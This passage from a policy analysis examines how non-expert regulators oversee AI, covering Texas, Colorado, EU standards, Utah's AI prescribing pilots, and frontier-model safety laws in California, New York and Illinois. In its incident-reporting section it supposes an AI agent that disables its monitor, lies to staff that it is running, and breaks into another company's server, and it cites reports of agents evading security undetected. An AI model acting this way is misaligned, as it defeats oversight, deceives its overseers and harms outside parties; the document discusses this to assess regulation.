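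The law gives companies little extra reward for adopting a framework. A company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while it "substantially complies" with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. But it gets the same protection if it discovers the violation through testing or a complaint, even if it follows no framework. Every company also gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, and the law presumes that it took reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise.

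Deciding which companies qualify would also be difficult. A building either has the required straps or doesn't, but if a company has followed 150 of the roughly 200 suggestions in NIST's profile, the attorney general would have to judge whether that is substantial compliance and whether the missing 50 mattered. The profile has no pass mark because NIST wrote it as a set of suggestions to choose from.

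The law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so NIST, a federal agency, can change the terms of a Texas defense by revising the profile. In its July 2025 AI plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from the agency's main framework. NIST could make similar changes to the profile without a vote by the Texas legislature.

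A Texas town can adopt a building code and hire someone to enforce it, but it can't fill the gaps in AI regulation itself, because the law overrides any local rule on the use of AI systems.

Colorado went further than Texas in a 2024 law but later abandoned that approach. The law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems. Companies that used such systems would have needed a risk-management program, and the law named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as guides to what was reasonable. If a company found and fixed a violation, following either one could also have helped it defend itself.

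The law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, about six weeks before the original was due to start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It also drops the required risk-management programs, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

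Companies will instead have to tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, and give explanations. The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it. The state attorney general will enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

The new duties are easier for a lay body to enforce, because anyone can tell whether a company sent a notice, while judging a risk-management program takes expertise. But a notice doesn't make the software any fairer, and the risk-management duties Colorado dropped might have prevented more harm. The frameworks may still matter informally. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will use them to show that they took reasonable care.

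### Europe's unfinished standards

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, relies on borrowed standards that had not yet been written at the time. The act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A company that follows a harmonized standard, meaning a European standard drafted at the European Commission's request, gets a presumption of conformity: authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies can comply in other ways, but they must then demonstrate compliance themselves.

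In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write the standards. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Where applicable, the standards were to include "objectively verifiable criteria", which would make them more like the roof strap rule than most existing AI standards are.

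CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline. In June, the Commission issued a new request that gave them barely ten weeks, until August 31, and they missed that deadline too.

In October 2025, the two bodies adopted an emergency measure to save time. If a draft did well in the public consultation, they would publish it without the usual formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they would address any comments from that consultation in the next version. This may have been the best way to get standards published, but it means a standard can take effect with problems people have already pointed out.

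The drafting has also been hard for outsiders to follow because CEN and CENELEC keep the minutes and participant lists on a platform for members. After a complaint from a civil society group, the EU's ombudswoman opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how the Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*). On November 27, 2026, she asked the Commission to make sure the process becomes more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

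With the standards still missing, the EU postponed the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated July 8, less than a month before the main high-risk rules were due to apply.

| | Original date | Revised date | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards from CEN and CENELEC | April 2025 | August 31, 2025 | One harmonized standard in effect |
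| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | Not yet in effect |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | Not yet in effect |

The same regulation also attributes the delay to the slow creation of national authorities to enforce the Act. In principle, the EU could have applied the rules on time, because the legal duties do not depend on the standards. The Act also lets the Commission write its own technical specifications, but none were ready. Companies would therefore have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and new authorities with few experts would have had to judge their guesses. The delay spared companies and regulators that confusion, but it left job applicants without the Act's protections for another 16 months.

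The first harmonized standard, EN 18286, took legal effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, so it covers process, like ISO/IEC 42001. The other standards were still under development in October, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). They include those on accuracy and robustness, where measurable limits would help an inspector most. Committees probably find it easier to agree on record-keeping than on acceptable error rates.

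The new dates leave little room for another delay. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists January 12, 2027, as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists May 30, 2027, for the logging standard, which covers the automatic records a system keeps of its own operation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must then check each standard against the Act before the standard creates a presumption of conformity. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the logging standard takes as long, companies will have about three months to adjust before the rules for stand-alone systems apply.

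## Utah's AI office and prescriptions issued by software

Europe postponed its rules for high-risk AI largely because the standards were not ready. Utah also has no technical standard for software that prescribes medicine, but it lets companies start under close supervision, which it loosens as good results accumulate. A regulator can do this without understanding how the software works, as long as it can find people who can judge whether a prescription is appropriate.

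### An office that can set rules aside

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 within the state's Department of Commerce. The office studies AI, recommends changes to the law, and runs a "regulatory sandbox" where companies can try things that the ordinary rules forbid or don't address. Each company signs an agreement in which the state promises not to enforce particular rules against it for one specified use.

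According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can grant this relief only if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts up to 12 months and can be extended at most twice, by a year each time. The office can end it at any time for any reason, and must by law audit the company while the agreement is in force.

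Utah's AI office specializes in AI, so it isn't quite a lay body, but it lacks medical expertise. Its director, Zach Boyd, is not a physician, and it relies on outside clinicians to review medical proposals. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, Boyd said that deciding who may do what in medicine was the Department of Commerce's "core expertise". That is a fair description of licensing law, but the work also requires knowing which drugs are dangerous.

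### Renewing old prescriptions

The first medical agreement, signed in October 2025, was with Doctronic, a health-technology startup. Its AI can renew about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. It cannot start a patient on a new drug or change a dose. The list excludes injectables and controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them.

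The company's proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), describes how the system handles prescription renewals. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The system checks a database of prescriptions for a more recent dose, then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and new health problems. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

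Physicians review renewals in three phases under the agreement. They check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone. Then they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists things to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce did set pass marks in a later pilot for mental-health medicines, which requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

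The first phase also had a flaw that anyone could have found with simple arithmetic. It required 250 patients across 190 drugs, or about 1.3 per drug, so the AI could have moved to lighter supervision before a physician had checked any renewals of some drugs. The office later changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group.

### The stages of the acne pilot

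On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI writes the first prescription as well. The pilot covers mild to moderate acne in adults. Patients pay $4.99 a month, upload photographs of their face and give their medical history. The AI chooses from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. Rules known as hard stops block some patients, such as those who are pregnant or have severe acne.

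Supervision loosens in three stages, but published accounts differ on the details. The middle column below follows Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, and the last column follows the office's description.

| Stage | Press account | Office's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
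| 2 | The AI issues prescriptions and physicians review them afterwards, up to the 500th patient | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after they are issued |
| 3 | Physicians check a weekly sample | Physicians check at least 10% each month, plus every reported injury or disagreement |

Nolla's chief medical advisor said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the second stage would cover roughly 500 more patients, which would put its end nearer the 600th patient.

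According to the office, the AI can advance to the next stage only if it reaches the required number of patients, agrees with the physicians at least 95% of the time, and never misses a hard stop. A serious injury at any stage pauses the AI's independent prescribing and brings back full physician review.

In Utah, a physician reviews what the software decided for a real patient, and officials count the cases where the two disagree, so they don't need to inspect the model or its training data. The method resembles the second reading at the chimney in Gujarat. New York City's vehicle permit relies instead on a company's signed statement that its car is safe.

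Requiring physicians to agree with an AI in at least 95 of its first 100 cases works well against mediocre software. An AI with a long-run agreement rate of 90% would have only about a 6% chance of passing, while one with a rate of 97% would have about a 92% chance.

### How much a clean record proves

Serious errors are harder to rule out because they should be much rarer than disagreements. If the AI makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

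- After 100 clean cases, (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* is about 3%.
- After 500 clean cases, (1 − *p*)^500 = 0.05, so *p* is about 0.6%.

These are upper limits, which can be approximated as 3 ÷ *n*. The true rate may be far lower, but if Nolla went on to treat 20,000 people, a rate of 0.6% would mean 120 serious errors. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a serious error.

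The calculation also assumes that the reviewing physicians notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit after 500 cases doubles to about 1.2%.

Sampling delays the discovery of errors. Suppose that in the last stage the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, one of them with a serious error, and physicians check 10%. They would need ten months on average to come across one, and the pilot lasts only twelve. Until then, the office would depend on patients and pharmacists to notice and report the harm.

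### Five months of renewals

In May 2026, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months, when physicians were still approving every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

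Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician accepted 91, the second accepted about six more, and neither accepted the last three. The 97% figure is generous because the second physician saw only cases that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the score but not lower it. Also sending the second physician some of the accepted cases would fix this.

Both 91% and 97% are below the 98% threshold in the mental-health pilot, though the two pilots may define agreement differently. But a request for more information doesn't mean that the renewal was dangerous. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that none of the disagreements reported so far rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety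 incident. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about convenience.

The AI declined to approve the other 28% of cases. Physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those they reviewed, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but the results so far come from the untuned version. The office could restart the count after any significant change.

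Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the recommendations, so these figures have the same weakness as an internal audit. The office has since started an independent review. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that physicians who check an AI's recommendations in bulk may approve them without scrutiny. This probably did not happen in every case, since the first physician questioned 9% of the recommendations. The office could test for it by mixing a few deliberately wrong recommendations in with the real ones, before anything reaches a pharmacy, and counting how many the physicians catch.

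### The doctors Utah asked, and the board it did not

Medical experts reviewed the Doctronic pilot before launch, but the state's medical board did not. In a letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The agreement included a promise to share results with the board.

The board asked the state to suspend the program immediately. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because somebody has to consider whether the dose is still right, side effects have appeared and the drug is still working. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment can stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

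The office and the licensing division refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot and that the agreement included many of their suggestions. They added that the board's role was advisory and that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal. The last point is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, since the AI could not yet send anything to a pharmacy by itself, but it does not address the complaint about consultation.

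The drug list is evidence for the board's complaint. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), physicians and pharmacists recommended removing several risky drugs before launch, and Doctronic did so. But the list still included flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats that can cause dangerous heart rhythms in some patients. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns about such drugs, the office proposed removing flecainide, and it is no longer on the list.

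The same memorandum addresses a problem that could be spotted without medical knowledge. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot. Catching this was useful, but it happened about four months after the public announcement. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars such disclaimers from the start and requires the company to submit its terms for review before launch.

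Criticism also came from outside Utah. The American Medical Association urged caution and wanted clinicians to remain central to prescribing (Medical Economics, 2026). Public Citizen supported the board's call for suspension and said the office should defer to the board on medicine. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said the state had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license" (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Bressman does not necessarily oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards comparable to those for doctors.

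The office and the board have since set up a joint working group. Boyd told KSL that board members helped develop the Nolla pilot, so this time the state consulted them before approval. New proposals will also go to outside evaluators for clinical and technical checks.

### Harms that a second opinion can miss

A physician who checks the AI's decision usually relies on the information the AI collected. If something important is missing, the physician can agree with a wrong decision.

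Doctronic's database check shows which prescriptions a patient has filled. According to the office's memorandum, it may not show information such as recent blood tests, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, or a note that another doctor has stopped the drug. Drug Topics (2026) gives the example of lisinopril, a blood pressure medicine, noting that a pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure but the AI can't. The office acknowledges that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

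Utah's AI office considered requiring access to each patient's full medical record but decided against it. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and many of them would have had trouble meeting the requirement. Ordinary practice isn't always better informed. Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without consulting a doctor, and busy clinics often approve renewals from a queue with little review. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and that it record the reasons when patients decline. This is defensible, because people who run out of medicine also come to harm. But the office can't tell from a high agreement rate how often the missing records mattered.

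Some harms also develop too slowly to be noticed on the day a prescription is renewed. Long-term use of prednisone, a steroid, can weaken bones, and chlorthalidone, a diuretic, can upset the balance of salts in the blood. For chlorthalidone, the memorandum proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician's visit at day 90. A clerk could check that both had happened. Nolla asks its patients to check in weekly, which should reveal irritated skin but not antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which clindamycin can encourage and which may harm people other than the patient.

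Deliberate misuse is another gap. An outside security test of Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate manipulation. The office replied that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the system from supplying controlled substances. The hard stops are the stronger part of this reply because they limit what an attacker could gain. The claim about typical users doesn't address the finding, since attackers are not typical users and a review of 250 ordinary patients might not include any.

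The list of permitted drugs probably protects patients from all these harms more than the stages do, because it limits how bad a mistake can be, while physician review limits how often the AI makes one. The wrong acne cream usually causes sore skin, but a blood thinner given to the wrong patient can cause fatal bleeding. The office says it is less willing to test a use when an error would do more damage or be harder to undo, and acne was a sensible choice on that basis.

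However, Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, and Nolla is exploring birth control and would like to treat patients as young as 13. Five hundred acne cases without problems would be almost no evidence that software can safely prescribe birth control pills, whose rare side effects include blood clots.

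## State laws on the most advanced AI models: California, New York and Illinois

Utah can judge prescribing software by asking physicians whether they agree with it. State offices that oversee the most capable general-purpose AI models have no comparable test. Their laws concern disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, so an office cannot wait for 250 cases and count the errors. California, New York and Illinois instead require companies to write down how they manage the danger and to report serious failures. Someone in state government then has to judge whether the documents are any good.

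### What the companies have to write

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

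A large developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, and how it stops people from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders were involved. Normally every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company.

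SB 53 sets no standard for any of this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of the bill that developers simply have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. They must then do what they wrote, because the state can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. This rewards vagueness, since a company that promises 200 hours of weapons-related testing before each release breaks the law if it does 150, while one that promises "appropriate testing" can hardly break it.

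A clerk can still check things like whether the framework covers all ten subjects and whether the company justified each major change within 30 days, as the law requires. Rivals and researchers can compare one company's promises with another's. But only an expert can judge whether the promised tests would detect a dangerous model.

New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

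Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect in 2027, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes. Unlike the other two laws, it requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as a first for a state law.

### Who reads the documents

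California's SB 53 has AI companies report to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. Companies file through a portal listed on the Cal OES page for the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, so the technical staff closest to this work are probably cybersecurity specialists. The bill itself appropriated no money for the work.

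OES has hired at least one person from the field, Michael Chen, who previously worked at Oxford on *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report about carrying out SB 53.

New York created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The law charges the office's full costs to the large developers. If the office cost $10 million a year and eight companies split the bill equally, each would pay $1.25 million, a negligible amount for companies of their size.

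| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office that receives reports | OES | DIGIT |
| Money | None in the law itself | Developers share the costs |
| Power to write rules | Only to accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
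| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| First public summary of incidents | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |

A financial regulator is a sensible choice for this work because its staff are used to demanding documents from companies that are richer and better informed than they are. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also gives them a familiar task, checking company filings, that requires no knowledge of AI. Every large developer must file a statement naming its major owners and three contacts, and renew it every two years.

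Reading a safety framework takes technical expertise, and DIGIT's first full-time hire was a lawyer. The office made the hire in September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The new deputy director, Marc Gilman, had been general counsel of the software company Theta Lake, according to a Chinese-language report by 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. On November 17, New York's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

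For technical help, New York is building a $55 million research center at Binghamton University. According to 張, the center will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks, and the state wants it to bring together more than 80 researchers. The state's support is generous, but the center may have to work from the same documents as everyone else, because the RAISE Act's reporting provisions don't entitle DIGIT or its advisers to test an unreleased model or read a company's internal records.

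### One incident, step by step

Suppose a developer uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent switches off the software that monitors it, tells staff that the monitor is still running, and breaks into another company's server. Nobody is hurt. In California, the report would travel as follows:

1. **The developer decides whether it has to report.** The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require an injury, a death or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the behavior shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deciding whether it does is the hardest technical judgment in the process, and the company makes it alone.
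2. **The developer files the report.** It has 15 days. The form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. If someone faces imminent death or serious injury, the company must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
3. **OES reviews it.** Somebody should now ask whether this was a freak event or a habit, whether other models share it, and whether the fix works. These are questions for an expert with access to the agent's logs. SB 53 requires a review but sets no deadline for it, and gives OES no specific power to demand the logs.
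4. **OES decides whether to tell anyone.** It may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after giving strong consideration to trade secrets and security. An emergency office is well suited to this step, since it already knows whom to call.
5. **The attorney general decides whether to sue.** The break-in doesn't itself violate SB 53. The attorney general could sue if the company failed to report, misled the public about its risks, or broke its own framework. Proving a broken framework would probably take expert witnesses.

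A company that reports an incident promptly and has kept its promises faces no penalty under SB 53, however alarming the incident. That is reasonable if the aim is to encourage candor. But neither OES nor the attorney general can use SB 53 to order the company to stop running the model.

The penalties are small where they apply. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty section doesn't cover them.

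A developer would have to report the same incident to New York sooner, and would find it harder to delay the start of the deadline. In California, a developer might argue that it hadn't "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating, whereas New York's 72 hours can start once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. But both states use the same four categories of incident, so a company that decides in good faith that its agent's behavior falls outside them doesn't have to report it to either state.

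### Incidents the definition misses

Events in 2026 showed that those categories were too narrow. California Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on September 18, 2026, describes AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security measures and hack other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It asks officials to consider widening the definition to cover "recently reported incidents", which suggests that companies were not clearly required to report them already.

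Theft of model weights is another gap in SB 53's reporting rules. If a criminal gang copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have to report it under the relevant category only if someone died or was injured. The law's whistleblower protections use a broader definition that includes damage to property, and the legislature could have used that wording for reporting too.

California's process for keeping the law current would not have caught either problem. Each year, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it is not required to do so for the definition of an incident.

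The narrow definition also makes OES's first year hard to judge from outside. OES gives no count of reports on its reporting page, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Beginning on January 1, 2027, OES must produce yearly summaries of anonymized, combined information. A summary with no incidents would be as ambiguous as the missing bias audits in New York City. It could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies didn't recognize what they saw, or that serious events fell outside the four categories. The number would be more useful if OES also published how many reports it received from the public, how many it followed up, and how long each review took.

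*Trust but Verify* says California still has to get several choices right, including how it handles incident reports. It defends SB 53 on the grounds that companies hold most of the expertise, so the state should let them design their own safeguards and then check their claims. So far, the law is much better at letting companies design safeguards than at checking what they claim.

### What METR found at Anthropic

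A case from November 2026 shows what verification by experts can add. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got access to internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

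The pace of progress matters for safety because it determines how long everyone has to prepare. If the pace doubles, a dangerous ability that would have arrived in 12 months arrives in six. If a company reviews its framework once a year, what used to be two years' worth of progress now happens between reviews.

An emergency-services analyst reading the August report could hardly have discovered that the growth rate was understated, because nothing on the page would have looked wrong. An expert with only the report might have been suspicious, but would have needed the company's data to work out the size of the understatement. METR had both the expertise and the data. A state that hires good people also needs to get them access to company data.

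METR's readers did not see most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That concern may be genuine, but the redactions leave the public having to trust METR much as it previously had to trust Anthropic. A state office bound by confidentiality could read the full version. SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years, but has no provision for sending it to OES.

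Understating the acceleration may also not break any of these laws. California and New York prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith, which would include an honest underestimate.

Insiders could supply some of the same expertise at no cost to the state. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. It doesn't protect an engineer on another team who reports the same danger, though California's general whistleblower law may. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

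### Would yearly audits fix this?

Illinois requires a yearly review by an independent expert. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 also required a yearly outside audit, with a public summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but the final version has no audit section. A New York developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to hire any.

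Unlike OES, an auditor can interview staff, compare the framework with what engineers did, and look for incidents that the company never reported. How much an auditor can do depends on access, because rare events are easy to miss. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks a year and hide something from staff in 20 of them. An auditor who reads 1,000 task records at random has only about a 2% chance of seeing any of the 20. To do better, the auditor has to be able to search all the records and choose which ones to read. A company could offer much less access than that and still call it an audit.

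The next difficulty is finding enough auditors. Anthropic gave access to six METR staff. If eight companies qualified as large frontier developers and each audit took a team of that size, the work would occupy 48 people full-time. The organizations with experience of the work, such as METR and Transluce, are small, and every AI company and government wants the same people. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out, three of its 18 writers and advisers had moved to new jobs, one each at OES, Anthropic and OpenAI.

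A shortage of auditors gives companies another kind of leverage over them. When few firms can do the work, each depends heavily on a few clients. Accounting firms could supply staff quickly and would be good at checking whether a company followed its procedures, but they would be much less likely to notice if those procedures tested for the wrong thing.

Someone also has to act on an audit's findings. According to 張, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google told New York's City Council in October that they could not promise to automatically hold back a model that had not passed an independent safety test.

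### Licensed private verifiers

California has approached the problem from the other end. Illinois will require audits, whereas California will certify auditors without requiring anybody to use them.

The original proposal was much more ambitious. Under the earliest draft of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would license private organizations for three years at a time, and each would certify AI models under its own safety plan. If a certified model later hurt someone, a court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. The bill's source was Fathom, an advocacy group, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026).

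This would partly suit a lay body, because the attorney general would have to judge a handful of certifiers instead of every new model, and companies would have a strong reason to seek certification. But the legal protection would make a lenient certifier very valuable. If a company expects $100 million in injury claims and thinks a certificate would save it a tenth of that, it should be willing to pay up to $10 million for one, and it would do best with the certifier least likely to refuse. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported false readings for far smaller fees.

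Legislators removed the presumption. They also removed a later draft's plan for a state commission with technical expertise. The final law instead requires the Government Operations Agency, which runs much of the state's administration, to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). In a lawsuit, an audit is now relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

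The final law answers the main questions about auditors only in part:

| Question | Answer in SB 813 |
| --- | --- |
| Who is qualified? | The agency decides, and must consider whether staff have "sufficient technical expertise" |
| Who pays? | The company may pay, at market rates, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result |
| Who chooses the verifier? | The company, if it wants one |
| What access does the verifier get? | Whatever the company agrees to |
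| What does the state receive? | A yearly report on the verifier's methods, funding and governance |

The agency will need help deciding what counts as sufficient expertise. The law requires it to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These companies may be willing to point out each other's weak tests, but they share an interest in auditors who are cheap and easy to satisfy.

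The bigger weakness is that the yearly report need not include the verifier's findings. The agency can withdraw a designation for incompetence or conflicts of interest, but it won't receive the results that would reveal these problems. It could ask for the findings and pay a second verifier to repeat a few of the tests. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

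Newsom's September order set earlier deadlines for the agency, which must now publish its criteria for verifiers by May 1, 2027, eight months before the law requires, and have the auditor registry under way by December 1, 2027. As a result, there should be some designated verifiers around the time Illinois's audits begin.

The order also asked whether California should put verifiers inside the companies' offices and require developers to have their safety documents checked. The resulting recommendations go further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline safety standards and require independent testing at every stage of a model's development. It should also be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. In New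 York, Hochul has also raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch", Spangler reports.

These proposals would fix the worst gap in SB 53, which is that the state can learn of a danger but have no power to stop it. Officials would also have to do far more. Someone would have to write the baseline standards, and the most obvious model, the NIST framework, sets no limit on risk. Deciding whether to order a shutdown would be even harder. OES is used to acting on incomplete information, as when it helps evacuate a town, but it can observe a fire directly. With an AI model, it would depend on the developer or a verifier to tell it how serious the danger was, and a mistaken shutdown could cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on the model. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will decide what happens to the recommendations.

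### Should a national body do this instead?

There is a good argument that states are the wrong level of government for this work. The federal government holds the most secret knowledge about biological and nuclear weapons, and a state employee without a security clearance can't use it to judge a model. Companies also sell the same models in every state. If eight companies qualify, the three state offices will each read eight sets of nearly identical documents and compete for the same few people to do it.

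California applied similar reasoning to its own cities. SB 53 bars cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, can't write its own rules on this.

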